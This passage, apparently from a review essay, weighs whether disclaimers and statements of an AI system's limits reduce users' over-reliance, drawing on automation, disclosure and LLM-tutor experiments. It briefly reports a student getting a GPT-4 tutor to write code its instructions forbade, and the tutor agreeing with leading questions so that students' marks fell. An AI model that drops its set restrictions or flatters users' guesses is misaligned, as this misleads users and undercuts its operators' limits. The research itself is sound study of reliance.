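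The researchers call this looking but not seeing. Four people are too few to show how common it is, but only four of the 77 students who rejected the false diagnosis had similar gaps in their recall. A notice to check important answers depends on users comparing the answer with the source. The tenant could open the lease to the right page, see a paragraph about giving notice, and close it, satisfied, without registering that the number in it is sixty.

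Drivers can fail in a similar way. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested 106 drivers on a track in cars with highly reliable automation that the driver still had to supervise. After about half an hour without trouble, the vehicle ahead pulled out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders to supervise had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers still crashed while looking at the obstacle. Explicit instructions about the system's limits and the drivers' responsibilities did not prevent these crashes. The researchers concluded that these drivers expected the car to deal with the obstacle and did not understand that they had to act.

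Victor's result complicates the encouraging one from Beggiato and Krems, whose correctly informed drivers turned away from a side task when they might need to take over from the cruise control. Drivers must watch the road to take over in time, but watching it did not ensure that Victor's drivers would do so.

### What the experiments leave open

Every student who used an aid in Skitka's study or the Berlin experiments was warned that it could fail. Skitka compared people who had an aid with people who had none, and the Berlin group compared a warning with a warning plus experience of a failure. These comparisons show that people still make many errors after a warning and that experiencing a failure adds something to the warning. They cannot show that the warning did nothing, because no group used the aid without one. At the tenth fault in the study by Bahner and colleagues, such a group might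 have missed the problem 80 percent of the time, as the warned students did, or every time.

Some evidence suggests that warned people can do quite well. In the 2010 experiment, students who had never seen the aid fail opened 92 percent of the necessary readings, and about four in five rejected the false diagnosis. Only 26 percent rejected it in the study by Bahner and colleagues, which gave much the same warning. But the 2010 experiment admitted only students who had passed a test of their fault-finding skills, and its aid carried out the whole repair once the student confirmed the diagnosis. Either difference could have made students more careful, but neither experiment tested this. A warning may be more useful to people who are good at the task it asks them to check.

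The warnings were also vague. The students in Berlin had only a disclaimer, and were not told that the alarm might stay silent while the oxygen ran down, or which diagnoses were likely to be wrong. Beggiato's drivers read about the specific situations in which their cruise control would fail, and changed their behaviour before experiencing a failure. Part of the disagreement between the two positions may therefore come from testing different kinds of text. This can't explain all of it, because Victor's drivers had explicit instructions about the system's limits and some still crashed.

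Experience and information also overlap. A student who met a missed alarm in training learned that the alarm could stay silent, what a silent fault looked like on the instruments, and, from the experimenter's feedback, how well she had detected it. A good written description could have conveyed the first two, but the third is harder to put in a manual because it concerns the reader's own performance. The Berlin experiments combined all three. To separate them, a study would need a group that read an equally detailed account of the same two failures without experiencing them.

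Someone who has just seen an aid fail might start rejecting good advice along with bad. Neither Bahner and colleagues nor Reichenbach and colleagues measured how often people rejected correct diagnoses, so their results cover over-reliance but not under-reliance. Students in the 2010 experiment looked at more evidence before they decided, which suggests that they became more careful rather than merely more suspicious. But anyone who wants to stage failures needs to know whether the students also rejected correct diagnoses more often.

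### Systems with many functions

Experience affected only the function that had failed, and this may be the finding with the widest consequences. Bahner and colleagues see it as good in one respect, because their students could distrust the aid's alarm without distrusting its diagnoses. Lee and See recommend this kind of specific trust, which lets users keep the benefit of the parts that work. The practical drawback is that training has to include a failure of every function. The spacecraft aid had two relevant functions, so a trainer could cover both in an afternoon.

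A general-purpose assistant has many more. Suppose that a user calls on ten functions equally often, and that each fails once in 50 uses. She will need about 500 uses, on average, before a given function fails for the first time. To have met at least one failure of each, she will need on average

500 × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + ⅒) ≈ 1,460 uses

That estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the tenant notices every failure. The students in the simulation could learn that the aid had failed from a falling oxygen level or from an experimenter. Someone using a language model often gets no such feedback. If the tenant gives thirty days' notice and the landlord does not object, she may never find out that the lease required sixty.

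It is also unclear what counts as one function of a chat assistant. The spacecraft aid's alarm and its diagnosis did visibly different jobs. A chat assistant does rent arithmetic, reads dates and gives legal advice in the same box and the same confident tone, so the tenant has to decide for herself where one function ends and another begins. If she catches it misreading a date, she may become careful about dates, about scanned documents, or about anything to do with the lease. Bahner and colleagues contrast their own result with earlier work by Muir and Moray, which found that distrust spread from one function of a system to another. We can't predict from the spacecraft experiments which of these would happen with a chat assistant.

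A maker could stage failures for users, as the Berlin group did in training, instead of waiting for them to occur. The maker would then have to choose which failures to show, and would face the coverage problem that Stringham and colleagues described for written limits. If experience carries over as narrowly as it did in the spacecraft simulation, users who had practised on the few kinds of error common enough to stage would be no more careful about other kinds.

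## The case that explaining limits can raise reliance

Students in the spacecraft simulations became more cautious after they saw the aid fail. But someone who has just seen a failure will also want to know why it happened, and a good explanation may undo some of that caution. Some research suggests that people who read a clear explanation of a system's weaknesses can rely on it more, even when it is wrong.

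### Looking for a camouflaged soldier

The best-known evidence comes from *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), which reports three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students looked at slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby army post, and decided whether each slide showed a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also classified each slide, sometimes incorrectly.

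*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, adds details of the procedure. Some students saw the aid's verdict only after they had reached their own. Students rated their confidence in themselves and in the aid, their trust in it, and how far they relied on it, once after reading the instructions and again after the test slides. Some students also read a short explanation of the aid's false alarms, in which it reported a soldier who wasn't there. They read that the aid can make mistakes because shading from a tree can look like a human figure.

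At first, students considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After they saw it make errors, students who had no explanation for the errors came to distrust even reliable aids and depended more on their own judgement. Students who knew why the aid might err trusted it more and relied on it more, and Dzindolet and colleagues report that this happened even when the trust was unwarranted.

The sentence about tree shading doesn't include the aid's error rate. It would be true whether shading caused a mistake on one slide in a hundred or one in ten. A student who read it learned why the aid could make a mistake, and might easily have concluded that mistakes were rare or excusable.

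The correctly informed drivers in Beggiato's study also kept trusting a system that failed, but they paid more attention in the situations they had read about. Dzindolet found that students relied more on the aid, but that doesn't show they looked harder at slides with trees in them.

### Why an admitted fault might raise reliance

The effect has at least four possible explanations, and they lead to different predictions about who will rely on a system more and when.

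People who know what caused an error may expect similar errors only where that cause is present. Suppose an aid has been wrong on five of 50 slides. A student with no explanation may expect it to be wrong one time in ten on any slide. If she then learns that tree shading caused all five errors, and that ten of the slides had such shading, she can estimate the error rate at one in two on shaded slides and close to zero on the other 40. If the explanation is correct, she has good reason to rely on the aid more for most slides and less for a few. If the errors had nothing to do with trees, she will accept too many wrong verdicts on the other 40. This account predicts that an explanation will matter most to people who have seen the system fail, because it gives them a reason to put less weight on those failures. It also predicts that an error on open grass, which tree shading can't explain, will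 reduce trust in the aid as much as an error with no explanation at all.

A source that admits its faults may also seem honest, and people may then be more willing to believe everything else it tells them. If so, the content of the admission should matter little. "This assistant can make mistakes" could raise trust almost as much as a precise account of which mistakes it makes, and the extra trust should extend to functions the statement doesn't mention. The effect should be larger when the admission looks voluntary than when it comes from an outside tester who has no stake in the system.

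Some evidence suggests that being told about a system's limits can affect trust more than what those limits are. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, a study of an automated system for recognising targets, people who learned the system's false-alarm rate trusted it more than people who did not, and their trust was no lower when the rate was high. This wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the researchers kept the system's overall reliability the same at both rates. People may also have trusted the system more because they knew what to expect from it, rather than because the disclosure seemed honest. In *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), an exploratory survey of 52 people, some respondents took AI disclaimers as a sign of honesty, but the survey measured only self-reported reactions and found no significant effect of where the disclaimer appeared.

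A list of faults can also raise reliance by leading users to assume that everything not on it is safe. The tenant might read that her assistant cannot handle handwritten amendments and conclude that it can handle anything typed. Cabrera's participants tended to rely more on the AI for items that had no description, which fits this account, although the difference was not significant. The effect can occur even if the user has never seen the AI fail. This account predicts more reliance only on unlisted cases, so if the makers leave a known fault off the list, users should be worse at catching it than if they had seen no list.

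Adding "this list is incomplete" to the list of limits would help distinguish this account from the one based on honesty. If people rely on the system because they think the list is complete, the extra line should make them more careful. If they rely on it because its makers seem candid, the line could increase their reliance because it is a further admission.

Finally, a warning may change who the user thinks is responsible for catching errors. If the assistant marks some answers as doubtful, the tenant may assume that unmarked answers are sound and leave the checking to the assistant. Skitka's students followed more wrong instructions if they felt that the aid had taken over responsibility, but that correlation doesn't show that a warning caused the feeling. A warning could just as well have the opposite effect. If it reads "You are responsible for checking these answers," the tenant learns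 that a mistake will be her problem, which should make her check more.

Whether a notice raises or lowers reliance should therefore depend on its wording. A notice that makes users responsible for checking should lower reliance, and one that suggests the system checks itself should raise it. In either case, users may change how much they check without changing how accurate they think the assistant is, so a researcher who asked only about trust could miss the effect.

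Dzindolet's results fit the confined-errors account best, because the explanation prevented the loss of trust that came from seeing the aid fail, but they don't rule out the others. A student might have thought the aid's makers were honest because they mentioned tree shading, or assumed that shading was the aid's only weakness. To separate these possibilities, an experimenter could give the same text to people who had seen a failure and people who hadn't, and tell some that it came from the maker and others that it came from an outside tester. The experimenter could then score the cases the text lists separately from those it doesn't.

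### Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest

Many professional rules require doctors and financial advisers to disclose a conflict of interest, which they have if they gain personally from what a patient or client decides. This disclosure has much the same purpose as a statement of an AI system's limits, which is to make people treat the advice with more caution.

*The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) tested whether clients do. The first experiment had 240 participants, recruited from the public in Pittsburgh. Half acted as advisers and half as choosers, who picked one of two lotteries. Each lottery was a roll of a die for small prizes, such as gift cards and chocolate bars. In a pilot test, 98 percent of people preferred lottery A, and on average they were willing to pay about $30 for its full set of prizes, compared with about $11 for lottery B's.

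The adviser wrote a recommendation on a form that listed every prize, gave it to the chooser, and watched while the chooser decided. Advisers with no conflict received a roll of the die whichever lottery the chooser picked. The others received one only if the chooser picked B, the worse lottery. The researchers required some of these advisers to disclose this incentive on the form and told the rest not to mention it.

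| | No conflict (27 pairs) | Conflict not disclosed (52 pairs) | Conflict disclosed (41 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers who recommended the worse lottery | 7 percent | 77 percent | 88 percent |
| Choosers who picked the worse lottery | 7 percent | 42 percent | 76 percent |

Among choosers whose adviser recommended the worse lottery, 81 percent complied when they knew about the adviser's conflict of interest, compared with 53 percent when they did not. Those who knew also trusted the advice less and were less pleased with their choice. Advisers who disclosed their conflict recommended the worse lottery slightly more often, but this doesn't explain the difference in compliance, because both percentages include only choosers who received that recommendation.

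Choosers had not misjudged the prizes either, since they could see the full list and those with conflicted advisers still rated lottery A as more attractive on average. But after a disclosure they felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about refusing. Sah and colleagues call this the panhandler effect, after the American word for a beggar. Once both people know the adviser will gain, the chooser may take the disclosure as a request for a favour.

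Someone using a chat assistant should feel little of this pressure, because the assistant won't lose a prize if they ignore its advice. Sah and colleagues also found that the pressure fell when people could decide in private or change their minds later, and the tenant can usually do both. It also fell when an outside source disclosed the conflict, or when the adviser and the chooser did not both know that the chooser had heard about it.

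*Insinuation Anxiety*, a related paper by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, found that people also worry that rejecting advice after a disclosure will look like an accusation of bias. The worry persisted whether the disclosure was voluntary or required by law, but it was weaker when the disclosure came from an outside source. A user who treats a chatbot as a person might feel some of this worry. If so, a notice from the maker would be safer than an admission from the chatbot itself.

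Admitting a weakness also differs from admitting a motive. The disclosure in the Pittsburgh lottery experiment gave choosers a reason to doubt their adviser's intentions, and they trusted the advice less. Dzindolet's students trusted the aid more after an explanation about tree shading, which gave them no reason to suspect anyone's intentions. Reliance rose in both studies, but for different reasons, so the lottery experiment doesn't support the idea that people rely on a system because its admissions seem honest. The lottery experiment would be a closer parallel for an assistant whose maker earned a commission on the products it recommended.

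The experiment does show that people can trust advice less and still follow it more, so lower trust ratings after a warning don't necessarily mean that users are safer.

Some disclosures by people have an effect more like the one Dzindolet found. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023), a review of this research, distinguishes social pressure from a second effect, in which people take a disclosure as a sign of expertise and find the adviser more persuasive. A client might assume, for example, that an adviser who has invested in a fund must know a lot about it. *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) found this effect with a blogger who disclosed a conflict of interest, but the effect weakened when people thought carefully about the disclosure. Users may similarly assume that a system with a precise list of faults comes from people who understand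 it thoroughly. In that case, the list should raise reliance most among users who only skim it.

Disclosure can also affect the adviser. Earlier work that Sah and colleagues cite suggests that advisers who have disclosed a conflict of interest may feel free to give more biased advice, an effect known as moral licensing. In Pittsburgh, bad recommendations rose from 77 to 88 percent, which is consistent with this effect, but the rise was not statistically significant. AI developers could be tempted in the same way. If a company felt less need to fix a fault after publishing a warning about it, users could accept more wrong answers even if none of them read the warning.

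### When higher reliance is an improvement

Supporters of stating limits can reply that some users should rely on a system more. The students in Dzindolet's research distrusted even reliable aids after seeing them make errors. If an explanation led those students to rely again on an aid that was better at the task than they were, it corrected under-reliance.

Whether extra reliance helps depends on the cases where the user and the aid would give different answers. Let *p* be the share of all cases in which the aid is right and the user, working alone, would be wrong. Let *q* be the share in which the user would be right and the aid is wrong. The aid's accuracy, *r*, then differs from the user's own accuracy, *h*, by *p* − *q*, because the cases that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. If an explanation makes the user side with the aid on an extra fraction *d* of each kind of disagreement,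 her accuracy changes by

*d* × (*p* − *q*) = *d* × (*r* − *h*)

Extra reliance of this indiscriminate kind therefore helps if the aid is more accurate than the user and harms if it is less accurate.

Suppose a student working alone judges 70 of 100 slides correctly. An aid judges 80 correctly, including 20 that she would get wrong, but it is wrong on ten that she would get right. After seeing a few of its errors, she ignores it and scores 70. An explanation then persuades her to side with it in half of their disagreements, so she gains ten slides, loses five and scores 75. Now suppose the aid judges only 60 correctly, including ten that she would get wrong, and is wrong on 20 that she would get right. If the explanation changes her behaviour in the same way, she gains five slides, loses ten and scores 65.

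In both cases her over-reliance rises and her under-reliance falls, although one explanation helped her and the other did harm.

The explanation in Dzindolet's study helped students who would otherwise have rejected an aid that was more accurate than they were. It did harm when it led students to rely on an aid that was less accurate than they were. Whether someone should rely on an aid therefore depends on their own accuracy as well as the aid's. An aid that is right 85 percent of the time is a good guide for someone who is right 70 percent of the time, but a poor one for an expert who is right 95 percent of the time.

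An explanation can also help people use a poor aid if it helps them tell the aid's right verdicts from its wrong ones. In the example, the worse aid was wrong in 20 of the 30 disagreements. The student could still gain from it if the explanation raised her acceptance of its right verdicts by more than twice as much as her acceptance of its wrong ones. Knowing about tree shading might help, since she could look for trees before accepting an alarm. But she could also apply the explanation too widely and dismiss a real soldier beside a tree as a shadow. The formula gives that error the same weight as a false alarm, though in a real search it could be much more serious.

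Even with a good aid, more reliance eventually stops helping. On Mozannar's multiple-choice questions, people who had the language model's help but no training scored about two points higher than the model alone. They would have lost that advantage if an explanation had led them to accept every answer. They were already using the model for many of the questions it could answer and they could not, and relying on it more would have meant giving up correct answers of their own.

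The tenant's accuracy also varies with the question. She may be worse than the assistant at calculating a rent increase, so an explanation that leads her to accept its arithmetic more often will probably help her. But she can read the notice period correctly almost every time if she has the lease open. If explaining why the assistant misreads scanned dates reassures her so much that she stops opening the lease, she will accept errors she could easily have caught.

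## Whether warnings improve judgement or only reduce reliance

Supporters of stating limits expect warned users to reject more wrong answers while still accepting the right ones. Sceptics suspect that a general warning, if it has any effect, makes users slightly more doubtful of every answer. Both sides predict that users will accept fewer wrong answers, so measuring only that can't show which side is right.

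Suppose the tenant asks her assistant many yes-or-no questions about her lease, and it disagrees with her first answer on 100 of them. The assistant is right on 60 of these, and because each question has only two possible answers, the tenant is right on the other 40. She adopts the assistant's answer in 48 of the 60 cases where it is right and in 28 of the 40 where it is wrong. She ends with 60 correct answers out of the 100, 48 from the assistant and 12 of her own.

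| | Right answers adopted, of 60 | Wrong answers adopted, of 40 | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 48 | 28 | 70 percent | 20 percent | 60 |
| General warning | 36 | 20 | 50 percent | 40 percent | 56 |
| Warning that affects only wrong answers | 48 | 12 | 30 percent | 20 percent | 76 |

The general warning in the second row lowers both of her acceptance rates by 20 percentage points. It leads her to reject eight wrong answers but also twelve right ones, so she finishes four answers worse off even though her over-reliance falls from 70 to 50 percent. The warning in the last row improves her judgement, because it leads her to reject 16 wrong answers and no right ones.

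### When a general drop in reliance helps

On two-option questions, the effect of any warning comes down to a subtraction:

change in correct answers = wrong answers no longer adopted − right answers no longer adopted

Let *W* be the number of disagreements in which the AI is wrong and *R* the number in which it is right. If a warning lowers the user's acceptance of wrong answers by a proportion *b* and her acceptance of right answers by a proportion *a*, the change is

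*W* × *b* − *R* × *a*

A general warning lowers both by the same proportion *d*, so the change becomes

*d* × (*W* − *R*)

This is the earlier formula for extra reliance with the sign reversed, so a general drop in reliance helps only if the AI is wrong in more than half of the disagreements. In the tenant's case, *R* is 1.5 times *W*, so to help, a warning must lower her acceptance of wrong answers by more than 1.5 points for every point it lowers her acceptance of right ones.

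Some errors also do more damage than others. If adopting a wrong answer does *k* times as much damage as rejecting a right one, a general drop in reliance is worthwhile when *k* × *W* is greater than *R*. For the tenant, that means any *k* above 1.5. Giving thirty days' notice when the lease requires sixty could cost her a month's rent, while doubting a correct answer might mean spending ten minutes checking the lease. A maker worried about the more damaging errors could reasonably prefer the general warning, even though it leaves the tenant with fewer correct answers.

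The arithmetic holds only if she rejects the answers she doubts, but she might check them instead. If the warning led her to look up a random quarter of the 76 answers she adopted, she would fix about seven of the 28 wrong ones, keep all the right ones, and finish with about 67 correct.

A general warning can also work selectively if the user already has a sense of which answers are weak. If the tenant felt uneasy about 24 of the answers she adopted, and 16 of those were wrong, a warning that led her to reject all 24 would leave her with 68 correct, even though it contained no information about where the assistant fails. But her unease may be a poor guide. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) point out in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* that a language model's invented answers can be as fluent and confident as its correct ones.

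### A tutor that lowered students' marks

In spring 2024, Bo, Kumar and colleagues tested a disclaimer in an upper-year database course at a Canadian university (*Disclosures & Disclaimers*). Students could use a chat tutor built on GPT-4, a model since superseded, for a bonus assignment. Of the 219 students enrolled, 199 completed the assignment and 188 used the tutor. The first question had five options, and students could select any number of them. They answered on their own, then revised their answer with the tutor's help.

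Each student read one of three texts before opening the tutor. One was the tutor's system prompt, the standing instructions that governed its behaviour. Another was a short summary of its goals and restrictions, which explained that it would give hints but no code or direct solutions. The control group read an unrelated text about education. Separately, for some students in each group, the system prompt included an instruction to end every reply with a disclaimer about the tutor's limitations, which GPT-4 wrote afresh each time. A typical disclaimer advised students to verify the information because the tutor might not know their full context.

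On this question, students lost an average of 0.10 marks out of 1 by revising their answers after using the tutor, while their confidence rose by 0.94 points on a seven-point scale. Bo and colleagues partly attribute this to the question, which included the option "None of these". Students tended to ask whether a particular option was correct, and GPT-4 tended to agree that it was.

| Outcome | With disclaimer | Without disclaimer | *p* |
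|---|---|---|---|
| Change in mark, out of 1 | −0.05 | −0.14 | .06 |
| Options changed after using the tutor | 1.04 | 1.26 | .19 |
| Words per message to the tutor | 26.0 | 22.0 | .03 |
| Change in confidence about the topic, seven-point scale | −0.44 | −0.72 | .24 |

The *p* column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the disclaimer had no effect, and researchers usually call a difference significant only if that value is below .05. The value for the difference in marks is just above .05, although Bo and colleagues conclude that disclaimers may effectively reduce over-reliance. Students who saw the disclaimer did write longer messages, perhaps because it prompted them to supply more detail. The two groups did not differ significantly in how helpful they rated the tutor or how much they said they trusted it.

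Even a significant difference in marks would not have shown whether the disclaimer improved students' judgement or only made them use the tutor less. Revising with this tutor lowered marks on average, so anything that made students use it less would have raised their marks, and ignoring it completely would have avoided the loss.

The disclaimer may have improved students' judgement as well as reducing their reliance, but the evidence is weak. Students who saw it changed about 17 percent fewer options than the others. If their changes had been as good or bad as everyone else's, their average loss should also have been about 17 percent smaller, falling to roughly 0.12 marks, but it was 0.05. Neither difference is significant, and a calculation that combines two uncertain figures is even less reliable.

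The texts about the tutor's purpose had no significant effect on marks or on how many options students changed. However, students who read the system prompt gained less confidence in their revised answers than the control group (*p* < .05), which was desirable when so many revisions were wrong. Opening messages also differed significantly between the three groups. Students who had read the system prompt were more likely to put the question in their own words rather than paste it in.

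Students who read either text, and so knew what the tutor was for and what it would refuse to do, expected more of it before they used it. Their ratings of how helpful it would be rose by 0.36 points, compared with 0.03 in the control group (*p* < .05). After use, their ratings fell by 1.28 points, compared with 0.83 in the control group (*p* = .05), so they were more disappointed. The restrictions also tempted some students to break them. One who had read the system prompt reported steering the tutor off topic and getting it to write code, both of which the instructions forbade.

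No student mentioned the disclaimer in their written comments. Several asked for accuracy figures or citations they could check. One wanted a guarantee that any mistake would be the tutor's and not theirs, which would relieve them of the checking that a disclaimer leaves to users.

### Law-school questions and jars of beans

An experiment needs plenty of both right and wrong advice to separate better judgement from a general drop in reliance. Bo, Wan and Anderson supplied both at equal rates in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025). They recruited 400 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and excluded three who failed attention checks. Each person answered two difficult logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in photographs of two jars. Participants first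 answered alone, then read advice generated with GPT-4o and answered again.

One group saw only the advice. A second saw the same advice followed by a fixed disclaimer, almost identical to the typical caution in the classroom study. A third saw the advice with colours marking the words the model had been least certain about. The fourth read advice that argued for an answer without stating it, so they had to work out the answer themselves.

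The results for the LSAT questions, counted only where a participant's first answer differed from the advice, were as follows.

| Advice shown | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Right advice accepted ÷ wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 56 percent | 34 percent | 1.17 |
| With disclaimer | 44 percent (*p* = .05) | 29 percent (*p* = .2) | 1.62 (*p* = .04) |
| With uncertain words coloured | 38 percent (*p* = .01) | 48 percent (*p* = .1) | 1.35 (*p* = .2) |
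| With the answer left implicit | 37 percent (*p* = .002) | 42 percent (*p* = .2) | 1.54 (*p* = .09) |

The *p* values compare each group with the one that saw only the advice. Colouring words and withholding the answer cut over-reliance more than the disclaimer did, but people in those groups also rejected more of the right advice, though the increase was not significant. Only the disclaimer reduced both errors. Neither reduction was significant by itself, but the ratio in the last column, which Bo, Wan and Anderson use to measure appropriate reliance, improved significantly.

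That ratio can rise even when someone's judgement has not improved. The tenant's rose from 1.14 (80 ÷ 70) before the general warning to 1.20 (60 ÷ 50) after it, although she finished with fewer correct answers. The gap between the two acceptance rates is a safer measure of discrimination, since hers stayed at 10 points. On the LSAT questions, the gap was 10 points with advice alone, 14 with coloured words, 21 with the answer left implicit and 27 with the disclaimer, so the disclaimer did best on both measures.

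Bo, Wan and Anderson compared the ratio between a treated group and the advice-only group twelve times, across the two tasks and three ways of scoring the estimates, and this favourable result was the only significant one. If the twelve comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce at least one significant result nearly half the time. The LSAT task also had only two questions.

The disclaimer also did not significantly change how many LSAT questions people got right. Across all groups, participants were correct 36 percent of the time before the advice and 46 percent after it. They would have scored 62 percent if they had followed the advice whenever it was right and kept their own answer whenever that was right. Better reliance need not produce better scores, partly because these questions have five options. Someone who rejects wrong advice and keeps her own wrong answer has relied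 appropriately by this measure, but she still gets the question wrong. On questions like these, *W* in the formula should include only cases where the user's own answer was right.

With the jars, reliance was a matter of degree. A participant who guesses 400, reads advice of 600 and settles on 500 has moved halfway, and so has given the advice a weight of 0.5. If anyone who moved more than halfway counts as relying on the advice, then:

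| | Helpful advice accepted | Unhelpful advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 80 percent | 61 percent |
| With disclaimer | 74 percent | 53 percent |

Neither drop is significant, but the two are similar in size, as they were for the tenant after a general warning. Under a stricter definition, which counts only people who moved almost all the way to the advice, the disclaimer significantly reduced over-reliance, from 32 to 21 percent (*p* = .02). The rise in under-reliance, from 53 to 61 percent, was not significant. On average, people who saw the disclaimer gave the advice significantly less weight, but their estimates were no more accurate.

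The disclaimer may have worked better on the LSAT questions because participants could follow its instruction to verify the advice by checking the argument against a short passage. They couldn't count the hidden beans in a jar, so the only way to be careful there was to discount the advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson suggest instead that the advice about the jars was longer and more complicated, so some people took it as a shortcut and others ignored it. The experiment didn't test either explanation. If the first is right, a disclaimer should help the tenant most on questions she can answer by checking her lease.

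People who saw the disclaimer spent about as long on the advice as people who did not, so they probably did little extra checking. The experiment couldn't show whether a disclaimer prompts people to look things up, because the researchers had asked participants not to consult outside sources.

The disclaimer did seem to make people's confidence better calibrated. When they switched to the model's answer on an LSAT question, their confidence rose less if that answer was wrong than if it was right (*p* = .04), a pattern no other group showed. Across all four groups, people's confidence rose more after wrong decisions about whether to rely on the advice than after right ones. People who saw the disclaimer also rated the advice as less helpful, but not as less accurate.

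### Medical warnings

Checking often means asking someone else, particularly in medicine. *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (Bickmore, 2021) tested whether a spoken disclaimer would lead people to consult a doctor. Thirty-two adults each read four scripted questions about medicines to simulated voice assistants, whose recommendations clinicians had all judged harmful in context. In one script, a person taking a blood thinner asked about a headache, and the assistant recommended aspirin and similar painkillers, which can be dangerous in combination with blood thinners. For each participant, two of the four assistants added that their information was no substitute for a doctor's advice.

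Participants then said they would contact a doctor or other health professional in 19 of the 64 cases with a disclaimer, compared with 4 of the 64 without one. Some of the paper's *p* values don't match its test statistics, so the counts are a safer guide. Still, a difference this large among 128 cases would be unlikely to arise by chance.

It is less clear how much safer these people would have been. In 54 of the 128 cases, participants said they would do what the assistant had suggested. Bickmore reports that this depended on whether the assistant had repeated the question back accurately, but reports no effect of the disclaimer. In the 15 additional cases that ended with a call to a professional, the participant might otherwise have taken the medicine or looked for more information elsewhere (as participants chose to do in 43 of the 128 cases). The disclaimer could have prevented harm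 only where the participant would have taken the medicine. Participants were also telling a researcher what they would do, and someone with a headache at midnight may not wait for the doctor's surgery to open.

Because every recommendation in the experiment was harmful, participants had no correct advice to reject. In the formula, *R* was zero, so any fall in reliance would count as a gain. A warning that also sends people to a doctor after good advice would waste their time and money, but it would rarely harm their health.

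In interviews, some participants said the disclaimer reminded them to do more research. Others saw it as legal cover, or as too obvious to need saying. A few thought it made the assistant seem more professional, which fits the honesty account in the previous section.

A newer trial, *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026), found that a warning had no effect on what people did. In it, 186 fourth-year medical students read three case descriptions, each with two possible diagnoses. After a student chose one, a message attributed to ChatGPT argued for the other. For half of the trial, a prominent notice beside the message warned that ChatGPT can make mistakes and told students to check important information. Students changed their diagnosis in 15.9 percent of cases with the notice and 15.3 percent without it.

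Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the students already thought so little of ChatGPT's advice that a warning could not reduce their reliance on it further. The students gave the advice half the weight that people typically give advice in similar experiments. This may explain why the results differ from those of Bo, Wan and Anderson's experiment with LSAT questions, where participants without a disclaimer accepted more than half of the wrong advice, so a warning could reduce reliance much more. But Kıyak and colleagues' trial doesn't rule out a real effect in either direction, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio of changing a diagnosis runs from below 0.5 to above 2.5.

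The researchers also made the cases ambiguous by deliberately including signs of both diagnoses in each. The trial is therefore a clean test of whether a warning changes how much people are swayed, but it can't show whether they were swayed when they should have been. Among students who kept their first diagnosis, 60 percent of those who saw the notice explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51 percent of those who didn't see it. The difference falls just short of statistical significance (*p* = .059). If it is real, the notice made some students think harder about advice they would have rejected anyway.

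### Becoming sceptical and acting on it

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin reviewed 18 studies of how people handle errors by AI advisers. They conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they compared. This is consistent with the experiments above, but only three of the 18 studies tested a general warning, including Bo, Wan and Anderson's experiment and the trial by Kıyak and colleagues.

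Spearing and colleagues (2025) gave participants information meant to discredit AI as a source before they read misinformation that an AI had written. Blanchard and colleagues report that this lowered participants' general trust in AI but did not reduce the influence of the specific false claims. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking) from verification (checking it) and from reliance on the answer afterwards. A warning can make people sceptical without leading them to check the answer or changing how much they rely on it. Most of the studies Blanchard and colleagues reviewed measured only reliance, so when a warning fails, we usually can't tell whether people missed it, didn't check, or checked and found nothing.

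The review is more positive about information on where a system tends to fail, and cites Cabrera's behaviour descriptions as improving reliance in three domains. But Cabrera's results isolate a benefit from the descriptions only in the woodpecker cases.

A recent experiment tested a more specific statement of limits and also found little effect. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in the United Kingdom to judge an AI that assesses photographs of skin lesions for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Beforehand, one group saw no examples of the AI's output, and three groups saw examples that were confident, unconfident or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and was also told that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph may greatly change the AI's prediction. Everyone then rated 15 predictions for trustworthiness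 and likely accuracy.

The people who learned the limit seem to have understood it, because they answered questions about it differently from the others. But their overall trust in the system was no different after the researchers adjusted for how trusting people were at the start. Their trust ratings for individual predictions did differ from those of the group that saw no examples. Whether these ratings were better calibrated depended on the measure of the AI's performance. Ventura and colleagues used six measures, and the two groups differed significantly in how closely their ratings matched three of them.

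Even that difference may not come from the stated limit. The group that was told the limit also saw two examples, and its results did not differ significantly from those of the group that saw the same kind of examples without the limit. Participants also never decided whether to follow the AI, so the study can't show that anyone would have accepted fewer wrong verdicts.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than what they read beforehand. The set of cases explained about 31 percent of the variation in how well trust matched performance, and the introductory text added about 3 percent. Much of that contrast may come from how the researchers measured the match. The AI performed better on some sets than on others, so two people who gave identical ratings to different sets would get different calibration scores. The two effects were almost the same size in the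 ratings themselves, where the cases explained 6.4 percent of the variation and the text a further 5.4 percent.

People's ratings did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases either, but they never found out which of the AI's verdicts were wrong.

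## Whether timing and detail decide the effect

Ventura's participants and Skitka's students learned about a system's weaknesses before they started, then had to remember the warning and work out when it applied. Supporters of stating limits can blame the weak results on these conditions and argue that a specific signal at the moment of decision would work better. Sceptics expect people to stop noticing that signal too.

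Say the tenant reads in her first week that the assistant misreads dates on scanned leases. A month later she asks when her lease ends. The statement can help only if she still remembers it, and also recognises that her lease is a scan and that the end date is one of the dates in question. If *m* is the chance that she remembers and *r* the chance that she then recognises the case, the statement reaches her decision with probability

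*m* × *r*

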